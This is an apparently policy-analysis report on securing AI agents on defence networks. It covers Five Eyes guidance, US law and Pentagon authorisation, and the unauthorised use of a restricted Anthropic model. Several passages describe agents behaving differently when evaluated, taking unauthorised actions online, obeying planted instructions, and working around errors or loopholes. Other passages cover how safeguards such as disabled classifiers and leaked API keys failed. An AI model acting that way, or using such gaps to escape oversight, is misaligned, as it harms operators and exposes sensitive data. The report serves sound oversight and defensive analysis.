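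Agents should be deployed in stages, starting with limited access and little autonomy. Operators then extend or withdraw both as they evaluate how the agent performs. Army Cyber Command takes a similar approach when it moves agents from a sandbox to the live network. However, the agencies have little confidence in the evaluations. They warn that current methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. If so, good results justify a small extension of access more easily than a large one.

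Finally, operators should be able to undo an agent's actions and return the agent to an earlier version that worked. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person. The agencies ask organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Operators can reverse a changed setting or, with a good backup, restore a deleted record, but they cannot undo a disclosure, so permissions and approvals have to prevent it.

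### "Low-risk and non-sensitive"

In the introduction, the agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In the conclusion, they recommend deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier work may follow. Officials can therefore cite the introduction to oppose putting an agent on a secret network, or the conclusion to support it.

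Other passages support both readings. The agencies recommend putting "high-risk agents" in separate domains and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were meant only for low-risk tasks. They also acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in defence. But they want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

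The agencies' announcements also differ. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept the stricter wording in a blog post that New Business reprinted, advising organisations to start small and "use agents only for low-risk tasks". The NSA (2026) omitted the restriction from its press release and mentioned only incremental deployment. CISA (2026) also omitted it from its notice, but warned against broad access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems". That warning is easier to reconcile with defence use because it permits narrow access to sensitive data.

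Read strictly, the wording would rule out almost all work on a secret network, even harmless chores such as reformatting meeting minutes, because everything classified is sensitive by definition. It would also rule out much of the work on GenAI.mil, whose users may enter CUI. The agencies probably did not mean to advise against all of this, since they gave the advice in one sentence of an introduction and never mentioned classified networks. More likely, they were writing for organisations in general and wanted them to begin with work where mistakes do little harm.

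### Whether the Pentagon's agreements conflict with it

There is no legal conflict, because other rules bind US national security systems, the legal category that includes classified networks. The agencies wrote for "government, critical infrastructure and industry stakeholders", and the NSA's release only encourages organisations in the defence sector to adopt the measures. The NSA wrote its 2024 guidance on deploying AI for a more specific audience of defence companies and the owners of national security systems, according to Potomac Officers Club's *NSA Releases Guidance on Secure Deployment of External AI Systems*.

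The Pentagon could be acting against good advice even though there is no legal conflict. The NSA's duties include protecting national security systems, and the guidance describes agents in the defence sector from its first sentence. Its advice therefore presumably applies to an agent that handles secret reports as well as to a company's billing agent.

The guidance applies only to systems that plan and act, so it becomes relevant to the Pentagon's 1 May agreements when administrators connect a model to databases and accounts. The Pentagon has not published what it will connect or with what permissions.

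A defender of the agreements could argue with some justification that isolation makes these networks safer for agents, and the agencies themselves recommend isolating agents where possible. An air gap prevents an agent from searching the live web, where anyone can plant instructions, and from downloading new software during a task. It also defeats tool "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name close to a legitimate one and waits for an agent to use it. An attacker who does get in will find it much harder to send anything out.

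However, several of the agencies' examples need no outside connection. The insider who has the firewall logs deleted is already inside the organisation. An outdated approval, an invented fact that passes between agents, and an agent with far too much access can all do harm on an isolated network, where the information at stake is also more valuable. An air gap can therefore make a task less risky without making the material less sensitive. It is a reason to allow some agents that the strict wording would exclude, provided that access inside the network is narrow.

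### Too cautious for cyber defence

Network defence is the best argument against the strict wording. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that by November CISA had dealt with numerous incidents in which attackers used agent toolkits against federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. It adds that an intrusion can go from first access to data theft in minutes. People cannot respond that quickly on their own. But an agent that defends a network has to read logs and lists of weaknesses, and may have to change running systems, so its work is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive.

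ASD accepted much of this in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a paper for security teams. It suggests that AI could carry out several response playbooks (prepared steps for handling an incident) in parallel and at machine speed, while people would keep control of high-impact decisions. An AI system should act by itself only where the action is narrow, reversible and approved in advance.

One scenario in the paper goes further by having an organisation's red team (the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses) give a model "relatively broad permissions" and data on the whole network. The model works out how an intruder could combine several minor flaws, such as a wrong setting and an excessive permission, to take over. This can hardly count as a non-sensitive task, because the result is as useful to an enemy as to the red team. ASD evidently does not apply its own sentence about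 non-sensitive tasks literally to cyber defence.

Everything on a classified network is sensitive, so asking what an agent can do and whether someone can undo it is more useful than asking whether the material is sensitive. But opening a file looks reversible because it changes nothing, even though the agent may then pass the contents to someone who should not have them. Rules about actions therefore have to come with permission checks on everything the agent reads.

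Human approval also slows the response where speed matters most. Help Net Security quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline "can still take an hour". Disconnecting a server is technically reversible, but on a military network it might cut off a unit in the middle of an operation. Commanders could decide before an attack which systems an agent may disconnect and which need a person's consent. Drawing up this list takes work, and it would need revising as operations change.

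Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, sees the same obstacle in civilian organisations. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he explains that attackers can use agents freely, while defenders must avoid breaking the systems they protect, so automated defence may fall behind. He advises defenders to find the lowest-risk actions and automate those. Many of these involve advising a person without touching the system. But he wants more research into how to prove that a "low risk" action really is low risk. Without such proof, the advice to keep to low-risk tasks depends on somebody's judgement about the network, which may be wrong. The British government is planning Cyber Shield, a national system of agents for cyber defence, so it does not regard the strict wording as permanent.

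The strict wording has another weakness outside cyber defence. The agencies describe agents as suited to "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks", but advise organisations to consider whether other methods, or dropping the task, would carry less risk. Ordinary software can often handle repetitive and well-defined work. If agents may do only such work, there is little reason to accept the extra risk of using them.

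### Whether defence agencies are ignoring it

Defense Opinion's *Focus Needed on Security of U.S. Artificial Intelligence Systems* argues that security needs more attention now that US defence agencies have begun to use agents, and cites the planning programme Project Thunderforge as an example. The Pentagon is plainly not following the strict wording of the guidance. Its staff build agents on a platform that holds CUI, and it is developing an agent tool that gives commanders options for targets, although choosing targets is not a low-risk task.

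Compliance with the practical conditions is mixed. Army Cyber Command's gradual method follows them fairly closely, whereas GenAI.mil, according to its launch announcement, would let people share new agents for immediate use. The agencies list monitoring among the "essential prerequisites", but some officials in the GAO's review did not know whether their AI projects would be monitored continuously after deployment. There is too little public information to tell whether the Pentagon is applying most of the 100 recommendations or very few on its secret and top-secret networks.

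### Later advice on stopping agents

Over the summer of 2026, agents under evaluation took unauthorised actions on the open internet, and the agencies shifted their focus from deployment to control. In a statement that UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* dates to 4 August, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected. He warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough. This is especially true of secrets, because an alert about a leak comes too late to prevent it.

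A week later, ASD (2026) responded to the case of the gym-booking assistant with a notice that repeats the words "low-risk, non-sensitive tasks", this time in advice to individuals. ASD told organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly, and referred them to its advice on AI in defence. It has not withdrawn the May sentence for organisations, but it did not repeat it to them in the notice.

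The NCSC followed on 20 August with interim advice, which it intends to replace with formal guidance. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, operators should always run agents in a sandbox that controls what the agents can communicate with, and should be able to "pull the plug" at once. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a software security company, added that somebody must be able to stop an agent "without a meeting". On a classified network, this person would need the right clearance, the authority to interrupt an operation, and enough access to see what the agent is doing. They would also have to be on duty whenever the agent runs.

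CISA and four allied agencies later issued guidance on AI services running out of capacity. These services measure use in tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Agents use many tokens because they reprocess earlier text at each step, and an attacker can exploit this to use up an organisation's supply. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that the agencies recommend reserving capacity for cyber defence, spreading work over several providers and, for critical infrastructure, keeping manual methods ready. Reserved capacity and staff who can work by hand matter more on an isolated network, which cannot send its overflow to an outside provider.

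On 16 October the NSA and CISA joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents that agents themselves cause. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but organisations that deploy agents can use them too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their new category, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's controls. An agent that obeys a planted instruction falls outside the category, because an adversary instructed it. In the port task, a search for informants would be a control incident if the agent began it unprompted, but not if the agent was following an instruction planted in a captured manifest. Investigators could tell the two apart only if the logs recorded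 what the agent had read.

The October document also asks operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The May guidance had warned that agents might find loopholes or bypass their instructions. October's firmer wording matters for old networks, where a folder with the wrong permissions may have done no harm for years because nobody thought to look in it. An agent searching for everything relevant to its task may well open it on its first day.

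## US law and Pentagon rules on AI security

The Five Eyes guidance does not bind the Pentagon, but Pentagon policy forbids running any system on its networks without a current authorisation to operate. This requirement applies to AI agents as it does to any other software, and the Pentagon's guide to authorising AI has no separate procedure for agents.

Congress ordered the Pentagon in December 2025 to write security rules for AI, and President Donald Trump ordered more in June 2026. These orders mostly require officials to produce policies, so their effect on any particular AI agent depends on what the officials write.

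### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which Congress sets defence policy. Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must cover AI systems and applications, and the models used in "national defense applications". Congress made no exception for classified networks. The section does not mention agents, but an agent is an AI system on any ordinary reading.

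Congress named seven threats that the policy must address. It did not define them, but they have fairly settled meanings among security engineers.

| Threat | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Model serialisation attack | An attacker hides code in the file that stores a model, and the code runs when someone loads the file |
| Model tampering | An attacker alters the model itself, for example by changing its weights |
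| Data leakage | The system reveals information to someone who should not have it |
| Adversarial prompt injection | An attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads |
| Model extraction | An attacker copies a model, often by training another one on its answers |
| Model jailbreak | A user words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions |
| Supply-chain attack | An attacker compromises a component before it reaches the Pentagon |

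A Pentagon policy that ignored planted instructions would therefore not satisfy the law. But the list is mostly about attackers, and none of its seven items covers an agent that deletes a valid record because it misunderstood its task.

The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, but Congress left their content to the Pentagon. The department might satisfy section 1512 either by requiring every agent's actions to go into a log that the agent cannot edit or by simply asking for "appropriate" monitoring, but only the log would help an investigator.

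The policy was due on 16 June 2026. The secretary also had to give the armed services committees a report by 31 August on how well the department's AI security practices work. The report must identify gaps, assess the risk from AI software that staff use without authorisation, and consider commercial products that control access to AI or protect it while it runs. Three weeks before the report was due, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still to come. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline. Section 1512 does not require it to publish either document, so their absence from the public record would not show that it missed the deadlines.

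AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires from contractors. The framework covers source code, model weights, training data and the software used for testing. It must address insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. A company that develops a very capable model for the Pentagon might therefore have to guard the weights on its own premises almost as strictly as the government guards a classified system.

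Contractors do not have to meet these standards yet. As Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains, the Pentagon must first finish the framework and then write it into its procurement rules and its scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. A separate rule already requires contractors to report cyber incidents. Section 1513 sets a deadline for a progress update to Congress, also 16 June, but none for the finished framework. It also directs the secretary to weigh the security benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

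Other sections of the act are less relevant to the daily use of agents. Section 1533 creates a team under the chief digital and AI officer to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). That is late for agents that staff are building now. Section 6601 has the NSA write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025). Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, welcomed parts of the bill in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), shortly before the Senate took it up. It thought seven provisions addressed hazards that could become national security threats if they occurred inside defence or intelligence agencies.

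Committee versions of the fiscal 2027 act deal with autonomous weapons policy, AI procurement and adversaries' AI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee would expand a demonstration of near real-time monitoring for the cyber defences of weapon systems. Similar monitoring could be useful for agents. Neither source describes a rule on what agents may open on a classified network, and Congress can still change the drafts before passing an act.

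### How an AI system gets its authorisation

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to apply the general authorisation process to AI. Much of the guide is advice that each part of the Pentagon may adapt. However, an older instruction makes authorisation compulsory, and an adapted process may not skip the required steps.

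The guide divides an AI system into a model and an infrastructure layer, meaning the servers, storage, networks and security tools around the model. Only the infrastructure layer needs an authorisation to operate. The model goes through a lighter process called "Assess Only", and the results go into the infrastructure's file.

The system's owner first works out how much harm would follow if the system leaked information, corrupted it or became unavailable. The owner then selects matching security controls from the catalogue for national security systems, and engineers install and test them. Meanwhile, another team documents the model's origin and training, scans the model for vulnerabilities and tests it. An assessor reviews the combined file before the authorising official decides. The official can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions and a plan for fixing the remaining problems.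 After approval, the security team must keep monitoring the system and review its controls at least once a year.

Many of the guide's suggested controls match what the Five Eyes agencies want for agents, including least privilege, protected audit records, backups and an emergency shutoff. But the guide presents them as priorities to consider, and lets the people running each project choose those that are appropriate and feasible. An official may accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored if someone documents and justifies the exception. This might be tolerable for a program that sorts photographs, but if an unmonitored agent can send messages, nobody would be in a position to stop it.

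The most useful existing requirement for agents may be the one for an agreement whenever an AI system exchanges data with a system outside its authorised boundary. The agreement sets out how the two systems interact and with what authority. For the port task, someone would have to write down what the agent may do with the ship database before its first query. Because the agreement covers only the two systems, it does not establish whether a particular analyst needs to know what is in a particular record. No agreement is necessary if the agent and the database are inside the same boundary, so a large platform that holds everything would avoid the requirement.

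The guide is least helpful on the most restricted material. For information in intelligence compartments, it refers officials to existing policies. It also omits "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request instead of trusting whoever is already inside. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a similar approach for agents, and compartments arguably need it more than any other part of the network.

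### Identity and NIST's controls

The Pentagon bases its security controls on a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST cannot compel the Pentagon to use new controls, but the Pentagon can choose to adopt them, as it did with the catalogue's fifth revision in October 2023. Section 1513 directs the secretary to draw on NIST's security publications as far as feasible. A voluntary NIST document on agents could therefore become a requirement within a few years.

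NIST has published two early proposals that cover AI agents. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", selections of existing security controls adapted to particular uses of AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. In February 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed project to examine how organisations can identify agents, limit their access and trace their actions to a responsible person.

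Identity is a hard problem because most access controls expect the user to be either a person or a service, such as a backup program that runs under its own account. An agent working for an analyst has features of both. Neither the analyst's login nor the agent's own account alone identifies both who made the request and whose need-to-know applies. A better system would send both identities with each request and grant access only to what both the agent and the analyst are allowed to have. The port agent could then open a report on the port if its analyst is approved to read it, but it could not open a report from a closed compartment or the analyst's unrelated files.

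### Why agents outgrow their authorisation

Suppose an official authorises the port agent in March. It uses one model, searches reports, reads a table of ship movements and saves drafts. In April the team installs a newer model. Under the Department of Defense guide, adding a model to an approved system does not usually require a new authorisation, but the security team must check that the risk is acceptable, and the official makes the final decision. In May the team adds a tool for sending messages within the same boundary. In June an analyst rewrites the agent's standing instructions to make it more persistent when a search fails. Each change looks minor, but by June the agent is quite different from the one the official approved.

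The rule on new models makes sense for software with one narrow job. A new version of an image classifier still classifies images, so testers can compare its error rate with the old one's. But a new model in an agent can use the same permissions in new ways, such as by working around an error message that stopped the previous model. The guide says a change in the system's risk should lead to a new authorisation, but someone has to notice the change first, and a vulnerability scan will not detect changes to the agent's written instructions.

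The official could forbid all changes, but the model would keep its known weaknesses, and the agent would still read new text and produce new output every day. The guide recommends that owners review what a system produces at least at each re-authorisation, in case it now belongs at a different Impact Level. This schedule suits a system that produces the same report every week, but an agent can combine harmless facts into a secret at any time between reviews.

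Continuous authorisation is the Pentagon's alternative to periodic approval. A system stays authorised for as long as its owners can show, through constant monitoring and active defence, that it remains secure. The department has criteria for conventional software teams, but it had not yet defined any for AI systems when it issued the AI guide in July 2025.

In September 2025, the Department of War announced its *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* (2025), a five-phase scheme for managing cyber risk under continuous monitoring. A summary of it describes a move from one-time authorisation to real-time decisions, supported by automation and dashboards.

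For agents, a sound version of this would have the official approve limits instead of a fixed configuration. The approval could list the data, tools and actions open to the port agent. Its team could then install a new model or improve the instructions if the changes passed automatic tests, but would need the official's approval to add the messaging tool. If the agent tried to go beyond the list, the system would block the attempt and suspend the agent.

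Dashboards can easily count missing software updates and failed logins, but an agent that follows a planted instruction can be fully up to date and use a valid login throughout. Continuous authorisation would catch this only if the monitoring covered what the agent read and did. Otherwise, an official could draw false confidence from the dashboards every day, instead of once every few years under the old process.

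### The argument from speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth takes almost the opposite view. In the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth argues that commercial models improve so quickly that a force using models "months or years old" gives up an advantage. He also thinks the department learns more from giving operators AI and collecting their feedback within days than from central planning. He therefore directs the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to arrange for the department to receive the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The plans include agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to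 kill chain execution", and a playbook for building office agents quickly and securely.

The memo lists authorisations to operate among the "blockers" to remove, along with obstacles in testing, contracting and data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

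This argument has some merit. An old model can be less secure than its replacement, and staff who wait too long for an approved tool may paste their work into an unapproved one. Some of the delay also comes from duplicated testing. If one official has already tested a model thoroughly, another can reuse the evidence, and the memo calls for more of this. For agents, tests of the model are still useful on another network, but the agent's permissions have to be tested again because the data and tools are different.

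Hegseth's argument is weak in that it treats reversible mistakes and disclosures alike. He writes in the memo of "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning", which is fine when an agent drafts an award submission badly. But if an agent shows an informant's name to the wrong analyst, the harm is permanent, whereas a month's delay usually sets work back by about a month.

The 30-day target is also far shorter than the roughly six months ChatGPT Mil took to reach even an unclassified platform. The Pentagon could get closer to the target by preparing tests and access limits before a model comes out, or by testing less. The memo gives managers more reason to test less, because the CDAO is to rank projects by speed and impact, while the public part of the memo sets no comparable measure of security.

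Its instructions on data could affect need-to-know more than any new model. The CDAO may direct the release of any department data to "cleared users with valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines. An office that refuses the CDAO's request has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary. The CDAO, rather than the people who hold the data, would then judge whether a user has a valid purpose, a test that seems close to need-to-know. The department ranks the CDAO's projects partly by speed.

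The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive sections 1512 and 1513, because they are statute, and a Pentagon board presumably cannot set aside the president's order on classified information either. It could probably waive parts of the requirement for an authorisation to operate, because the detailed requirements come from a departmental instruction. The board might also claim the power to waive individual provisions of the section 1512 policy for a favoured project, since Congress required the policy to exist but the Pentagon writes its contents.

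Lawfare argues that the act and the memo conflict less than the memo's language suggests. Congress and the Pentagon appear to agree on cybersecurity, it says, since Hegseth's idea of responsible AI includes using it "securely". But it adds that the Pentagon may carry out the act's provisions on assessing AI models with less concern for safety than the text implies. Programme managers have to comply with both the act and the memo in any case. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, by Lieutenant Sean Courtney, discusses the memo's 30-day requirement alongside the act's binding duties on security frameworks, assessment teams and AI sandboxes.

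### Whether the 2024 framework still applies

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced the Biden administration's rules for AI in national security, which were set out in National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework on governance and risk. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the phrase almost certainly includes it. The CDAO has continued to link to the framework on its website, but this doesn't give it any force. Policies that agencies wrote under the framework may survive until the agencies update them, which NSPM-11 directs them to do after new guidance comes out.

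The replacement directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also set a 3 September deadline for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with a classified annex, and a 3 October deadline for submitting baseline security practices and standard testing methods for White House review. If officials finished them, these documents could do more for agent security than anything in the old framework, because they would apply directly to classified networks. It is unclear how many were ready on time, and outsiders may never see the annex.

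Commentators disagree about the direction of the change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thinks the memorandum and an executive order from the same week show more caution than the administration's earlier approach. On access control, the Small Wars Journal reading is closer to the text. The text sets deadlines for security documents, but it also required agencies to start setting up, by 3 October, exchanges of data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves", meaning separately protected parts of their networks. The public text does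 not explain how such exchanges would respect compartments.

### The executive order on new models

The executive order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about what the most capable models can do in a cyberattack. It gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber skills. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

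The order does not add a check that an agent must pass before it runs on a defence network. Its test measures how well a model can attack systems, but an authorising official also needs to know how easily someone could turn the model against its users. A strong result would still give that official a reason to narrow the model's permissions, because a model that excels at finding weaknesses could do more damage inside the network if a planted instruction took it over.

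Early access could also make Hegseth's 30-day target easier to meet, because the 30 days start only at public release. The Pentagon could use the earlier period to test how a model handles planted instructions and restricted files. It would have to negotiate this testing with the developer in advance, because the order makes early access subject to limits on use and disclosure.

The government can also help developers choose the trusted partners who receive a covered model early, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Each new partner brings more accounts, staff and contractors through which an outsider might reach the model.

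## Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a contractor's access helped a small group of outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release and had made available only to selected organisations. The group got into a commercial service, not a military network, and seems to have done nothing harmful with the model. Dave Wajsgras of Everfox nevertheless wrote in The Hacker News that the incident, "if true", was a warning for US defence networks.

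### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, which gave chosen organisations the model for defensive security work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports 11 outside partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus about 40 other organisations. Anthropic added $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

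Anthropic restricted the model because of its skill at hacking. In the company's tests, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks. Engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening for ways to run their own code on other people's computers, and had complete attacks by morning. These are Anthropic's own claims, though Mozilla says it used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Glasswing was meant to give defenders such a model first, so that they could repair their software before attackers found the weaknesses.

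The plan depended on limiting access to a few people. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The group, however, got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, whose staff are in addition to the thousands Lindner described. Some official defenders were still waiting for access. Tech Brew (2026) noted in its headline that the group had Mythos before CISA did, although the NSA was reportedly using it.

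### How the group got in

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the unauthorised access on 21 April, citing documents and one unnamed person. It said that a handful of people in a private online forum had used Mythos regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord where members collect information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web, they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. This is good evidence that they had access to the model, but the evidence about how they got it is weaker. Most other outlets repeated Bloomberg's account, though their versions differ.

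The group needed to know where Anthropic hosted the model and to have credentials that would work there. It made what Business Today calls an "educated guess" about the location, based on the format of the web addresses Anthropic had used for earlier models. Information from a breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, helped with the guess. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a hacking group called Lapsus$ got into Mercor through a compromised open-source tool, LiteLLM, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data.

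The accounts differ most over the credentials. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* describes a member of the group who had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation on behalf of another firm. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used this contractor's credentials. The Next Web emphasises the guessed address and says only that someone at a contractor appears to have helped. If the address alone was enough, the restricted model had no access control, but if the group used valid credentials, the controls existed and still admitted people who had no right to use the model.

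Anthropic confirmed in April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The company said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

The company reported the outcome in August, in its second Risk Report. According to the summary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), contractors at data-labelling vendors (firms whose staff rate or write examples for training AI) exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. This is a secret string that a program sends with each request to show that it may use a service. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Nobody accessed the weights, and no customer data leaked. The summary does not mention Discord, but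 the month, the model, the vendor environment and the length of access all match Bloomberg's story.

The press had described a contractor with legitimate access, while Anthropic described contractors exploiting a flaw. These descriptions could both be right if the contractor had a legitimate account on the data collection platform and the platform exposed a key that the contractor should not have been able to see. The group would then have known from the guessed address where to use the key.

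Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but the company had been unaware of it for about two weeks. Bloomberg published its story 14 days after the launch, so a reporter's enquiry may well have alerted the company.

### What the group did with the model

The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, not for hacking. Business Today quotes the report as saying that members were interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". But Tom's Hardware says they avoided cybersecurity questions so that Anthropic would not notice them. Curious hobbyists and intruders trying to avoid notice would have sent much the same requests, so the requests alone do not show which the members were.

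The group also claimed to have other unreleased Anthropic models. That fits the August account, in which one key opened several.

The unauthorised access was not the only lapse around Mythos. Before the launch, Fortune had learned of the model because Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also admitted that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk with this model, but that the same standard would not be good enough for more capable models.

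No later case of outsiders using a restricted model seems to have become public in similar detail, but Anthropic disclosed a larger failure involving vendors in the same August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback vendors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and that the vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. These people were authorised users, so this was a safeguard failure rather than a break-in. The setting that turned the classifiers off also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

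### Use, theft and copying

An outsider can gain from an AI model by using it where it runs, stealing its weights, or copying its behaviour. The Discord group only used Mythos, which stayed on machines that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so Anthropic could end the access by disabling the key. The group kept any answers it had already received but could get no more.

Theft of the weights would have been far more serious, because the thief could run the model on other machines indefinitely and the developer could not switch it off. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) adds that the thief could run it without the developer's safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, have identical weights, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block more kinds of request. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and keeps Mythos 5 for invited organisations,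 but somebody who stole the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

Anyone who can query a model can copy it without a break-in by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI have accused China-based AI companies of doing this to leading US models. Anthropic's Risk Report counts an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the copy at tasks such as coding or hacking. To make distillation harder, Anthropic replaces the model's reasoning with summaries, because training on the reasoning improves a copy more than training on the final answers does. Anthropic describes this defence as "not yet highly robust". The Discord group could in principle have gathered enough transcripts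 in two weeks, but nobody has reported that it tried.

In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
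| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

This scale does not cover the April incident, because nobody took the weights. A developer could protect the weights very well and still let an unauthorised person query the model, because thousands of people need to query it and hardly anyone needs to copy the weights. The group was apparently closest to the amateurs in the first row, although an insider helped them.

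Two years after RAND published the levels, the leading developers had not got past the middle of the scale. Anthropic said in its August report that its protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that exploit previously unknown flaws. It said no leading developer can yet stop these attackers. In December the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a company at level 3 can keep out crime syndicates but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

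The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the report. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* says Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. The rating could therefore be wrong in its details, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point in August, when it said it could not stop the most capable states.

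Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that the developers are recruiting from the US intelligence agencies to improve their security. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to the weights, makes privileged users of its cloud systems prove their identity again every hour, and limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit slows down a thief who tries to copy them and gives defenders more time to notice.

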